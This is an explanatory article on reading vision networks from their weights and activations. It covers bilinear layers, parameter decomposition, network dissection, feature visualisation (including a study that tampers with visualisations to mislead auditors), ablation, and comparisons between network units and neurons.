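Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this to small classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, each with one bilinear layer. Given the weights and a chosen output, such as the digit 5, the method returns a ranked list of patterns viewable as images. For the 5, the first two patterns that raise the score respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of them lowered accuracy by just 0.01%. The top patterns were also very similar between training runs.

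Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvector method on a problem with a known answer. They trained a classifier to detect whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, and the largest eigenvector was a picture of that 1. Earlier investigators needed the training images and a hint to solve the same puzzle, but they were working on an ordinary network, to which the eigenvector method does not apply.

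Using it on an existing network therefore means changing the network. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that further training can convert a language model to bilinear layers, with about the same loss as would be expected if the model had used them from the start. The drop in performance seems small but may not be zero. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than the best standard ones, and proposes a modified layer to close the gap.

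Depth is a more serious problem. The output of one bilinear layer depends on products of two inputs, but with two layers it depends on products of four, and with ten layers on products of 1,024. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) explains that the full table for a deep network can be impractical to build, and uses the separate tables of its layers instead. The largest models that Pearce and colleagues studied were language models with up to 16 layers, which they analysed one layer at a time. They used sparse autoencoders to choose which outputs to analyse, so the method now required data.

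### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. In the earlier example with wheels, fur and lettering, the weights that write the three features into units A and B split neatly by column:

```
      wheel    fur     lettering
A     0.87    -0.87     0
B     0.5      0.5     -1
```

Each column and the weights that read the same feature back out form a component. The three components add up to the whole network. When an image contains only a wheel, deleting the components for the other two features leaves the output unchanged.

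Such a split is hard to find without knowing the features. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) start with a trained network, a sample of its inputs and a set of candidate components, and adjust the components by gradient descent towards three goals. The components must add up to the original weights. A few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output for any one input. Each must also be simple, meaning that it involves as few directions and layers as possible. At each step the method estimates how much every component matters for the current inputs, runs the network with only the most important ones, and penalises any difference from the original output.

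Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose true components they knew, including one that stored five features in two units. They recovered the components with small errors, such as making them about 10% too small. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a later version that almost eliminated this shrinkage on the five-feature network and on one that stored 40 features in ten units.

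In the original method, every component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components for AlexNet would take 60 billion numbers to store. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks language models into much smaller components, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A component of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix then takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. These methods have so far made their progress on toy networks and language models. It would be interesting to see whether they recover the curve circuit in InceptionV1, much of which is already known.

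### Fewer weights

Researchers interpreting InceptionV1 from its weights look at the largest ones and assume that the rest matter little. Training can remove the need for this assumption by forcing most weights to be exactly zero. If a filter has 576 weights and only one in a hundred is nonzero, the unit has about six connections to explain. Voss and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021 but considered it speculative whether findings from such a network would apply to an ordinary one.

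Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with a limit on the number of nonzero weights, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the model that a given task did not need, and what remained was often small enough to follow connection by connection. However, stricter limits made the models less capable, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge.

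Cutting connections after training is easier and works on existing vision networks. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that extracts a separate circuit from AlexNet for each of its thousand categories. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections to keep 85% of the original score, which is still far too many connections to read by eye. AlexNet was also not trained to work with few connections, so nothing in its training pushed each unit toward a single meaning.

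### Groups of contributions

Contribution decomposition uses images as well as weights. Melander and colleagues find groups of filters, like the one for black widows, by training a sparse autoencoder on the filters' contributions to each image's label. The autoencoder also shows how strongly each group acted on each image.

In ResNet-50, these groups matched ImageNet categories better than groups that the same procedure found from activations, especially in intermediate layers. Removing fewer filters was also enough to destroy the network's ability to recognise a category when those filters came from its group. Keeping only the group's filters left a network that recognised little besides that category. Melander and colleagues also traced the groups back to the pixels that activated them. Two groups associated with violins responded to things such as shiny wood and hands, even in pictures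 with no violin. This tracing helps show what a group is for, but it does not explain how the earlier layers detect shiny wood.

They also tried the method on ViT-B, a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through components called attention heads. The groups were again more useful than those based on activations, but switching them off worked less well than in convolutional networks.

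### Reading a vision transformer in words

A 2026 result goes further with transformers, and uses no images. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. An attention head does two jobs: it selects which patches to take information from, and it determines what information to pass on. The second job depends on a fixed matrix of weights, which a standard method, singular value decomposition, splits into a sum:

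W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction u is present in a patch and adds a proportional amount of the direction v, scaled by σ, to the network's running total. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so Gentile and colleagues could compare each v with the directions for thousands of words and phrases and describe it as a mixture of a few. In one head of the last layer, the mixture for the strongest v included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". A head three layers earlier had a v for pairs, described by phrases such as "two girls" and "comedy duos".

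To check these labels, the researchers used photographs of birds against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land. A language model picked out the terms whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set the strengths of those terms to zero. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy in the worst-affected group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of terms at random lowered both figures slightly. This is good evidence that the background labels were roughly right. Strengthening the terms relevant to a task had a much smaller effect, improving accuracy on flowers, aircraft and textures by at most one percentage point.

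Gentile and colleagues analysed the last four of the model's 24 layers. They left out the weights that select which patches to use and the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately between the attention steps. They therefore identified what the late heads can pass on, but did not give a step-by-step account like the one that exists for curves.

### How much of a network people can read

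| Method | What it needs | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Reading circuits by hand | Names for the input units | Selected circuits in InceptionV1 |
| Bilinear layers | A network built or retrained without ReLUs | One-layer image classifiers; 16-layer language model |
| Parameter decomposition | A trained network and sample inputs | Language models |
| Weight-sparse training | A new network trained from scratch | Language models |
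| Contribution decomposition | A trained network and many images | ResNet-50 and ViT-B |
| Splitting attention heads | A vision network with a matching text model | Last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP transformer |

The first row is the only one in which people have traced a visual feature all the way from pixels. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They reply that they studied these ten units unusually thoroughly, and that the basics of a family of units are usually clear at a glance. That may be true, but even the first five layers of InceptionV1, the ones closest to the pixels, contain 1,056 units, many of which the group examined for only a few minutes.

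Deeper in the network, units become harder to label because one unit can have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They found a clear example in InceptionV1, where a unit in one layer detects cars from windows above wheels, and its weights are easy to read. The next layer has no unit for cars and spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, so reading their weights one unit at a time no longer works.

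Even months of studying InceptionV1's ten curve detectors did not uncover all of its curve features. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to find additional ones that did not belong to any single unit.

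## Finding what a unit responds to

Researchers could read the curve circuit only after naming its input units, which they did by finding out what activates them. The same method works for any unit in any layer, because it requires running the network but not understanding the earlier layers. It produces a short label, such as "dog head", which can fit the unit's strongest responses but not its weaker ones.

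### Strongest images and synthetic images

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top few. In these studies, a "unit" of a convolutional network is usually a whole feature map, summarised for each image by its average or highest activation.

Someone then looks for what the top images have in common. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a 2015 study that took the 60 strongest images for each unit and asked people to name the important part of each. The unit's precision is the share of images that got the same label:

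precision = images with the label ÷ images inspected

If 50 of the 60 show lamps, the precision is 0.83. The 2015 study counted any unit above 0.75 as an object detector.

Photographs can mislead because things occur together. If all of a unit's strongest images show dogs on grass, it might detect dogs, grass or just fur. Feature visualisation gets around this by making an image from scratch. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The aim is to find

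x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the size of that penalty. R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for example. Starting from random noise, the computer repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that raises the total:

new x = old x + η × ∂(a − λR)/∂x

The three-by-three edge detector has weights of −1, 0 and +1 in each row. While the unit is active, ∂a/∂x for each pixel is that pixel's weight, so the left column turns black and the right column turns white. The middle column has no effect on the activation and would keep its random starting values. A small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels turns it grey and produces a tidy edge, but this grey is a result of the penalty and isn't evidence of what the unit responds to.

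The same is true on a larger scale deeper in a network, where images made without a penalty tend to look like noise. Gale and colleagues used a version that searches through the outputs of an image generator, with extra terms for realism and variety. Its pictures look much more like photographs, but it is harder to tell which parts are due to the unit.

### Matching units to labelled objects

With both methods, a person still has to come up with the name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step using Broden, a collection of images in which most objects, parts and materials have labels down to the pixel. The procedure is:

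1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with those of each labelled concept, and give the unit the name of the best match.

The measure of a match is intersection over union, or IoU, calculated over the whole collection:

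IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 2,000, with 500 in common, the IoU is 500 ÷ 2,500 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. This is lenient, since two 2,600-pixel regions that share only 200 pixels have an IoU of 0.04. But a much stricter threshold would rule out good detectors of common things. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1, even if the unit is active only on the concept.

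People then judged the automatic labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. For example, a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk".

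Because of superposition, a feature's direction need not line up with any unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues examined this problem by rotating the space of activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. As in the example with wheels, fur and lettering, the rotation doesn't reduce the network's ability to classify images, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So training tends to line up nameable concepts with single units far more than chance would. The test can't detect features that lie in other directions or that have no name in Broden.

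Bau, Zhu and colleagues later replaced the hand-labelled pixels with the output of a segmentation model, which marks the objects in any image (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020). They also raised the share of positions counted as active to 1%. They applied this method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 types of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched aeroplanes, although the training labels named only places such as runways and hangars.

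### Descriptions written by language models

Network Dissection can only choose from a fixed list. Language models that accept images can write a description freely. The software shows the model a unit's strongest images, often with the active regions highlighted, and asks what they have in common. A second step tests the answer. A model that has only the description, say "curved metal handles", predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each of a set of new images, and the description's score is a correlation:

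score = correlation(predicted activations, actual activations)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the unit's responses, and a score near 0 means that the description doesn't help predict them. The score depends heavily on which new images are used. If half come from the top of the unit's range and half are random, a description that fits only the strongest responses can still score well.

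### Can people predict a unit's response?

Before 2020, people had argued about whether feature visualisations were informative without measuring it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

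Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were feature visualisations. With ordinary photographs, the researchers' baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster on average. When they saw only one example, accuracy dropped to 65% with visualisations and 73% with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units chosen for their clear visualisations were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

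This is encouraging for anyone who wants to label units, but the task was about as easy as it could be. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range to find out the best that people could do. A participant could score 92% without knowing how the unit responds to the images in between, which are most of them. The example photographs also had an advantage over the synthetic images, since it is easier to match a photograph to another photograph than to a synthetic image. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants.

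A much larger experiment compared nine networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that neither a larger network nor more training images made units easier for people to interpret, with either kind of example. Units in the newest networks even seemed somewhat harder to interpret than those in older ones. InceptionV1 is an old network, so units in today's networks may not be as easy for people to label.

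### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues examined whole ranges of activation instead of the extremes. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet and kept the roughly 720,000 photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 were monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, which suggests that the unit detects monarchs. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

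Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but lets in other things. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = share of monarchs above the threshold + share of other images below it − 1

A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The butterfly unit scored 0.82 at its best threshold, even though more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

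Both numbers can be right because only about one image in 580 in the collection shows a monarch. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of monarchs and wrongly admits only 10% of everything else. About 1,180 monarchs and 72,000 other images would pass, so 98% of the images above the threshold would be wrong. The aeroplane unit in VGG-16 has the same problem. Bau and colleagues (2020) found that its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, but they gave aeroplanes and everything else equal weight. If the unit classified 85.6% of each correctly, then among 50,000 images with 100 aeroplanes it would flag 86 aeroplanes and about 7,200 other images.

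The false alarms show that these units can't recognise objects by themselves, but the units may still be useful, because the next layer combines each of them with hundreds or thousands of others. Gale and colleagues accept that whether to call them "object detectors" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories.

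Gale and colleagues looked at the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet. Buses activated it about three times as strongly as other images on average, but none of the 60 images that activated it most strongly was of a bus. Someone naming the unit from those images would have given it a different name.

Gale and colleagues also asked more than 300 people whether the images in a panel had an object, animal or place in common. Each panel held 100 synthetic images made for one unit of AlexNet. For the output units, which were trained on particular categories, at least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the panels. For units in the last convolutional layer, that many viewers said yes for only 4% of the panels. These results are not directly comparable with Borowski and colleagues' 82%, because the tasks differ. Gale and colleagues told people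 to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, but in Borowski and colleagues' task a person could use a shared texture to pick the right photograph without being able to name anything.

A language model shown only the 60 images that most strongly activate the butterfly unit would very likely describe it as "monarch butterfly". That description would fail in the second step only if the new images covered the unit's whole range.

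### The Mona Lisa circuit

A feature visualisation can be completely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified InceptionV1 so that a unit's visualisation showed whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while the network still classified photographs almost as well as before.

The trick works because feature visualisation starts from noise, and the images it passes through do not look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and built it into the network as a switch. In simplified form, the manipulated unit A computes:

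A = ReLU(F − kE) + ReLU(D − k(1 − E))

F is the original unit's activation and D is the activation of a decoy that detects an arbitrary pattern. E is the classifier's output, 0 for a photograph and 1 for a synthetic image, and k is a large constant. With k = 100, F = 3 and D = 7:

| Input | E | First term | Second term | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Synthetic image | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

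A behaves exactly like F on photographs but like D during feature visualisation, so the computer draws the decoy's pattern. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so a unit with a very negative bias can output zero for every photograph but still respond to synthetic images and dominate the visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues used this to give all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

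Nobody would produce such circuits by accident, so they matter mainly to someone auditing a network that another company trained and may want to disguise. But Geirhos and colleagues also found signs that visualisations can be misleading in networks that nobody had tampered with. They compared the activations that photographs of a category produce throughout InceptionV1 with those produced by the visualisation of the same category's output unit. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for crocodile photographs resembled those for the crocodile visualisation about as little as the activations for photographs of flowers or pizza did. The visualisation therefore activates the output unit largely through different processing than the photographs do.

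They also found 156 feature maps in ResNet-50 that stayed at zero for every photograph in ImageNet's training set. Visualisations of a sample of them looked as rich as those of other maps, though such maps contribute nothing to classifying those photographs. This is an extreme case of Lehky and Sejnowski's point about projective fields, which feature visualisation ignores.

The theory behind these failures starts from the fact that a feature visualisation shows only where a function peaks. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × left pixel + 0.1 × right pixel, and a second unit has the two weights swapped. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when only the left pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

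Geirhos and colleagues proved general limits on predicting a unit's activations from the images that activate it most and least. Suppose someone has those images and their two activations, and knows only that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. No method of predicting a new image's activation has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two. Nor can any method guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function changes very slowly as the image changes helps with this second, easier question. Full guarantees exist only for functions that are constant or linear in a single input variable.

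A guarantee is a high standard, though. Borowski and colleagues' participants answered a version of the top-or-bottom question correctly 82% of the time, so real units must be easier to interpret than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.36) that may help explain why: people found units easier to interpret when the first steps of the optimisation ran in a straighter line. They call this evidence very preliminary, and they do not consider feature visualisation a dead end. It seems reasonable to use it to suggest a label, then check the label on photographs from the unit's whole range.

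### Selective units and the network's answers

Even a correct label doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the effect of ablation with each unit's selectivity:

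selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for beds and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing more selective units does more damage to a network's performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

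In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides the damage done by removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. They confirmed the earlier finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it is a fairly good guide to the largest loss in any single category.

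Bau and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of units in VGG-16. For "ski resort", the four most important units in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. The table gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and accuracy over all 365 scenes:

| Units kept in the layer | Ski resort | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
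| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four had already lowered the ski resort figure to 64.0%. The pattern was similar across the other scenes.

Ablation has a weakness that Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. If two units do the same job, removing either one changes little, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the job doesn't matter. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. So they changed the training, adding a term to the loss:

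loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The penalty made an 18-layer network over two percentage points more accurate on a reduced version of ImageNet. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 could have its selectivity cut by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and it lost about two percentage points when selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity made every network less accurate. The penalty did not seem to simply move selectivity from individual units into combinations of them.

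That is strong evidence that networks can classify images without selective units, but an ordinary network, which does have them, may still use them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training images. This is a little hard to reconcile with Leavitt and Morcos's results, because their networks mostly had the penalty from the beginning and still learned well.

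Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found a clear role for selective units in a network trained on ImageNet without labels. They identified its face-, body-, scene- and word-selective units with the same images that neuroscientists use to locate such areas in the brain. They then removed one group at a time and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53 points on the ten most affected categories, which included several dog breeds as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Removing the scene units slightly raised accuracy on those ten categories. When they removed random groups of the same size, no particular categories suffered.

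The evidence so far suggests that a selective unit usually makes some difference to some categories, and that a group of them can make a large difference. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested whether face-, body- and scene-selective units in a wide range of trained networks were needed to predict fMRI responses in the matching areas of the human brain. Removing these units made little difference to the predictions, while using them alone made the predictions much worse. Testing the same network with different sets of images also gave very different "face-selective" units, so the label may depend almost as much on the experimenter's choice of images as on the unit.

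Hu and colleagues cite this study, together with that of Morcos and colleagues, as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance for the task. This study is weak evidence for that, because its ablations tested the prediction of brain responses, not the network's own accuracy. But their main argument does not depend on it. They separate three claims that people often conflate, each of which needs its own evidence: that a unit carries information about something, that the network uses this information, and that the unit performs a particular operation with it. Finding that a unit responds to beds supports only the first claim, while finding that its ablation impairs the recognition of bedrooms supports the second.

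Ablations can overstate or understate a component's role, according to Hu and colleagues. Briefly silencing one song area in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had also upset other circuits. In language models, later components can partly make up for a missing attention head, to a degree that varies with the input. A component may therefore have been active even if removing it has little effect, and a large effect doesn't show what the component was doing.

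For the third claim, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation precisely enough to predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. The unit that responds to beds might actually be detecting pillows or rumpled cloth. If it detects pillows, photographs of bare mattresses should barely activate it, and removing the unit should hardly make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms with no visible pillows.

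## Giving units and neurons the same laboratory tests

Physiologists find out what a cell responds to by varying one property of a stimulus in small steps, recording the response at each step and plotting the results as a tuning curve. This standard method is easy to apply to units in a network. If a unit and a neuron give similar curves for the same stimuli, that is some evidence that they detect the same thing.

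The three-by-three edge detector has a tuning curve that anyone can calculate. Take a patch that brightens steadily in one direction, by 0.3 per pixel, and turn that direction by an angle θ away from left-to-right:

activation = max(0, 1.8 cos θ − 0.5)

| θ | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.4 | 0 |

The activation falls to half its peak at about 50 degrees. Physiologists call this angle the half-width, and a smaller one means sharper tuning.

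### Stripes for vision transformers

Early layers of a convolutional network see only small patches of the image, so it is no great surprise that they contain edge detectors. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested whether transformers develop orientation tuning anyway. They used gratings, which are patches of soft parallel stripes, at 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions, or 720 images in all. For each unit they combined the responses to the four positions into one number, much as a complex cell ignores the exact position of a line. They then summarised the tuning curve with a selectivity index:

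OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| ÷ Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response at orientation θ minus the unit's lowest response. The formula treats each response as an arrow pointing at twice the angle, because stripes turned by 180 degrees look the same. It lays the arrows end to end, measures the distance from start to finish, and divides by their total length. Suppose a unit responds with 5, 2, 1 and 2 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Subtracting the lowest response leaves 4, 1, 0 and 1. The two arrows of length 1 cancel, so the index is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. A unit that responds equally to vertical and horizontal stripes, and to nothing in between, scores 0 even though its response depends on orientation.

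A transformer's running total has no natural units, since rotating it changes nothing, so Mohan and colleagues mainly tested features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a feature as selective if its selectivity index was higher than at least 95% of those computed with shuffled orientation labels. They also gave each layer a score that is high when gratings at similar orientations produce similar activations.

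In most of the models, this score rose over the early layers and then fell. Mohan and colleagues compare this to the primate visual system, where orientation selectivity peaks in V1. The training method mattered most. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, kept a high score through about the first 60% of their layers. AIMv2, which learns by predicting what comes next in a sequence, lost it within the first tenth of its layers. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches, and its score was still rising at the last layer. Half-widths stayed between about 15 and 40 degrees, the range that Mohan and colleagues treat as typical of V1.

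The study included no new recordings from animals, so the comparison with V1 rests on that range and on the rise and fall with depth. Despite the fall, the later layers had not discarded orientation. A weighted sum of activations could still recover a grating's orientation almost perfectly in every layer of every model, but other properties had come to dominate the later layers' activations. The layer score still seems to measure something useful, since its peak closely matched the best layer from which to start retraining six different networks for new tasks.

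### Shapes from a V4 experiment

Gratings are less useful for V4, where many neurons respond to the curvature of an object's outline. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) recorded from 109 V4 neurons in macaques while the animals viewed 362 stimuli, made from 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet the same shapes in white on black.

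They analysed the units with the formula that Pasupathy and Connor had used for neurons. It divides a shape's outline into pieces and predicts the response from the piece that suits the neuron best:

R = k × max over pieces [exp(−(c − μ_c)² ÷ 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² ÷ 2σ_a²)]

Here c is the curvature of a piece, from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and a is its angle around the centre of the shape. The two μ values are the neuron's preferences, the two σ values are its tolerances, and k sets the scale. One V4 neuron preferred a sharp point on the left (μ_c = 1, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 180°, σ_a = 23°). With k = 1, the formula gives:

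| Piece of outline | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Sharp point on the left | 1 |
| Blunter point on the left (c = 0.5) | 0.44 |
| Sharp point 45° away from the left | 0.15 |

A shape with both the blunter point and the misplaced one gets 0.44, because only the best piece counts.

Each unit's score was the correlation between its responses and those of the best-fitting version of the formula. The median for V4 neurons was 0.48, and most of AlexNet's layers had slightly higher medians. But unlike units, neurons respond differently to repeats of the same stimulus, which lowers their scores. After Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer.

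They also ran two controls. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units scored below 0.07, so the formula cannot fit just any set of responses. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, about 14% of units scored above 0.5, but none reached the top of the range found in V4 or in the trained network. This suggests that the architecture alone produces some apparent curvature tuning, but that the network needs training to reach the highest scores.

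A V4 neuron also keeps its preferences when a shape moves within its receptive field. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer failed this test. It fitted the formula very well at the centre (0.78), and 13 pixels to the left it still responded strongly overall, but to different shapes. Pospisil and colleagues measured this tolerance by comparing the responses at every pair of positions i and j:

tolerance = Σ covariance(i, j) ÷ Σ [SD(i) × SD(j)]

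SD is the standard deviation of the responses at one position. The result is 1 if the preferences are the same at every position and 0 if they are unrelated. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had medians close to or above the V4 median, which came from 39 neurons in another study. In the untrained network, units in the last layers very rarely reached the medians of the trained one, even though both networks have the same pooling and repeated filters, which engineers often expect to provide tolerance to position automatically.

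Pospisil and colleagues set no cut-off for calling a unit V4-like, so there is no single percentage to quote. In a random sample of 100 units from the seventh layer, many scored higher than the average V4 neuron, but only a few came near the best. Most of the 100 from the second layer fell well short. The best unit scored 0.77 for curvature and 0.91 for tolerance. The best V4 scores were 0.80 and 0.97, which came from different neurons in separate studies.

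That best unit responded most strongly to photographs of starfish and of upright, rabbit-like ears. For the most V4-like units in the sixth and seventh layers, the best photograph produced four to five times the activation of the best shape, so curvature can be only part of what they detect. Unit 113 responded to lines at one orientation, and others in its layer responded to textures, whether or not these belonged to an object's outline. Units in the middle layers looked more like V4, including one that preferred the lower edges of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and another that preferred upward points such as wolf ears and steeples.

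Pospisil and colleagues therefore recommend the middle layers as models of V4, even though later layers score higher on their own tests. That seems right, but they needed photographs to reach this conclusion. They point out that the same doubt applies to the neurons. A V4 neuron that seems tuned to curvature might also prefer the colour or texture of certain objects, and tests with white shapes could not reveal this.

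### Fine texture next to coarse

In the V4 study, researchers looked in a network for a kind of neuron that physiologists had already described, whereas high-low frequency detectors were found in a network first. Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found 15 units in InceptionV1's fourth layer that respond to fine texture (high spatial frequency) on one side and coarse or smooth texture (low frequency) on the other. A sharp object against a blurred background often activates them, but so does a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen.

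Schubert and colleagues had not expected to find such units. To measure tuning curves, they made synthetic images with a different frequency on each side, and varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. The weights explain how. The third-layer units that feed the detectors fall into two groups, one for high frequencies (H) and one for low (L). A simplified detector computes:

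ReLU(H_left − H_right − L_left + L_right)

Let H be 1 on fine texture and 0 on smooth areas, and L the reverse. An image with fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right gives 2. Its mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and a uniform image also gives 0. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet and two other networks, each about a third of the way through the network.

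Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe mouse neurons with a similar preference. They recorded V1 neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained a network, known as a digital twin, to predict each neuron's responses. They used it to generate 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible but should all produce at least 85% of the response to its best image. The next day they showed the mice these images, and the same neurons' average response was 75%.

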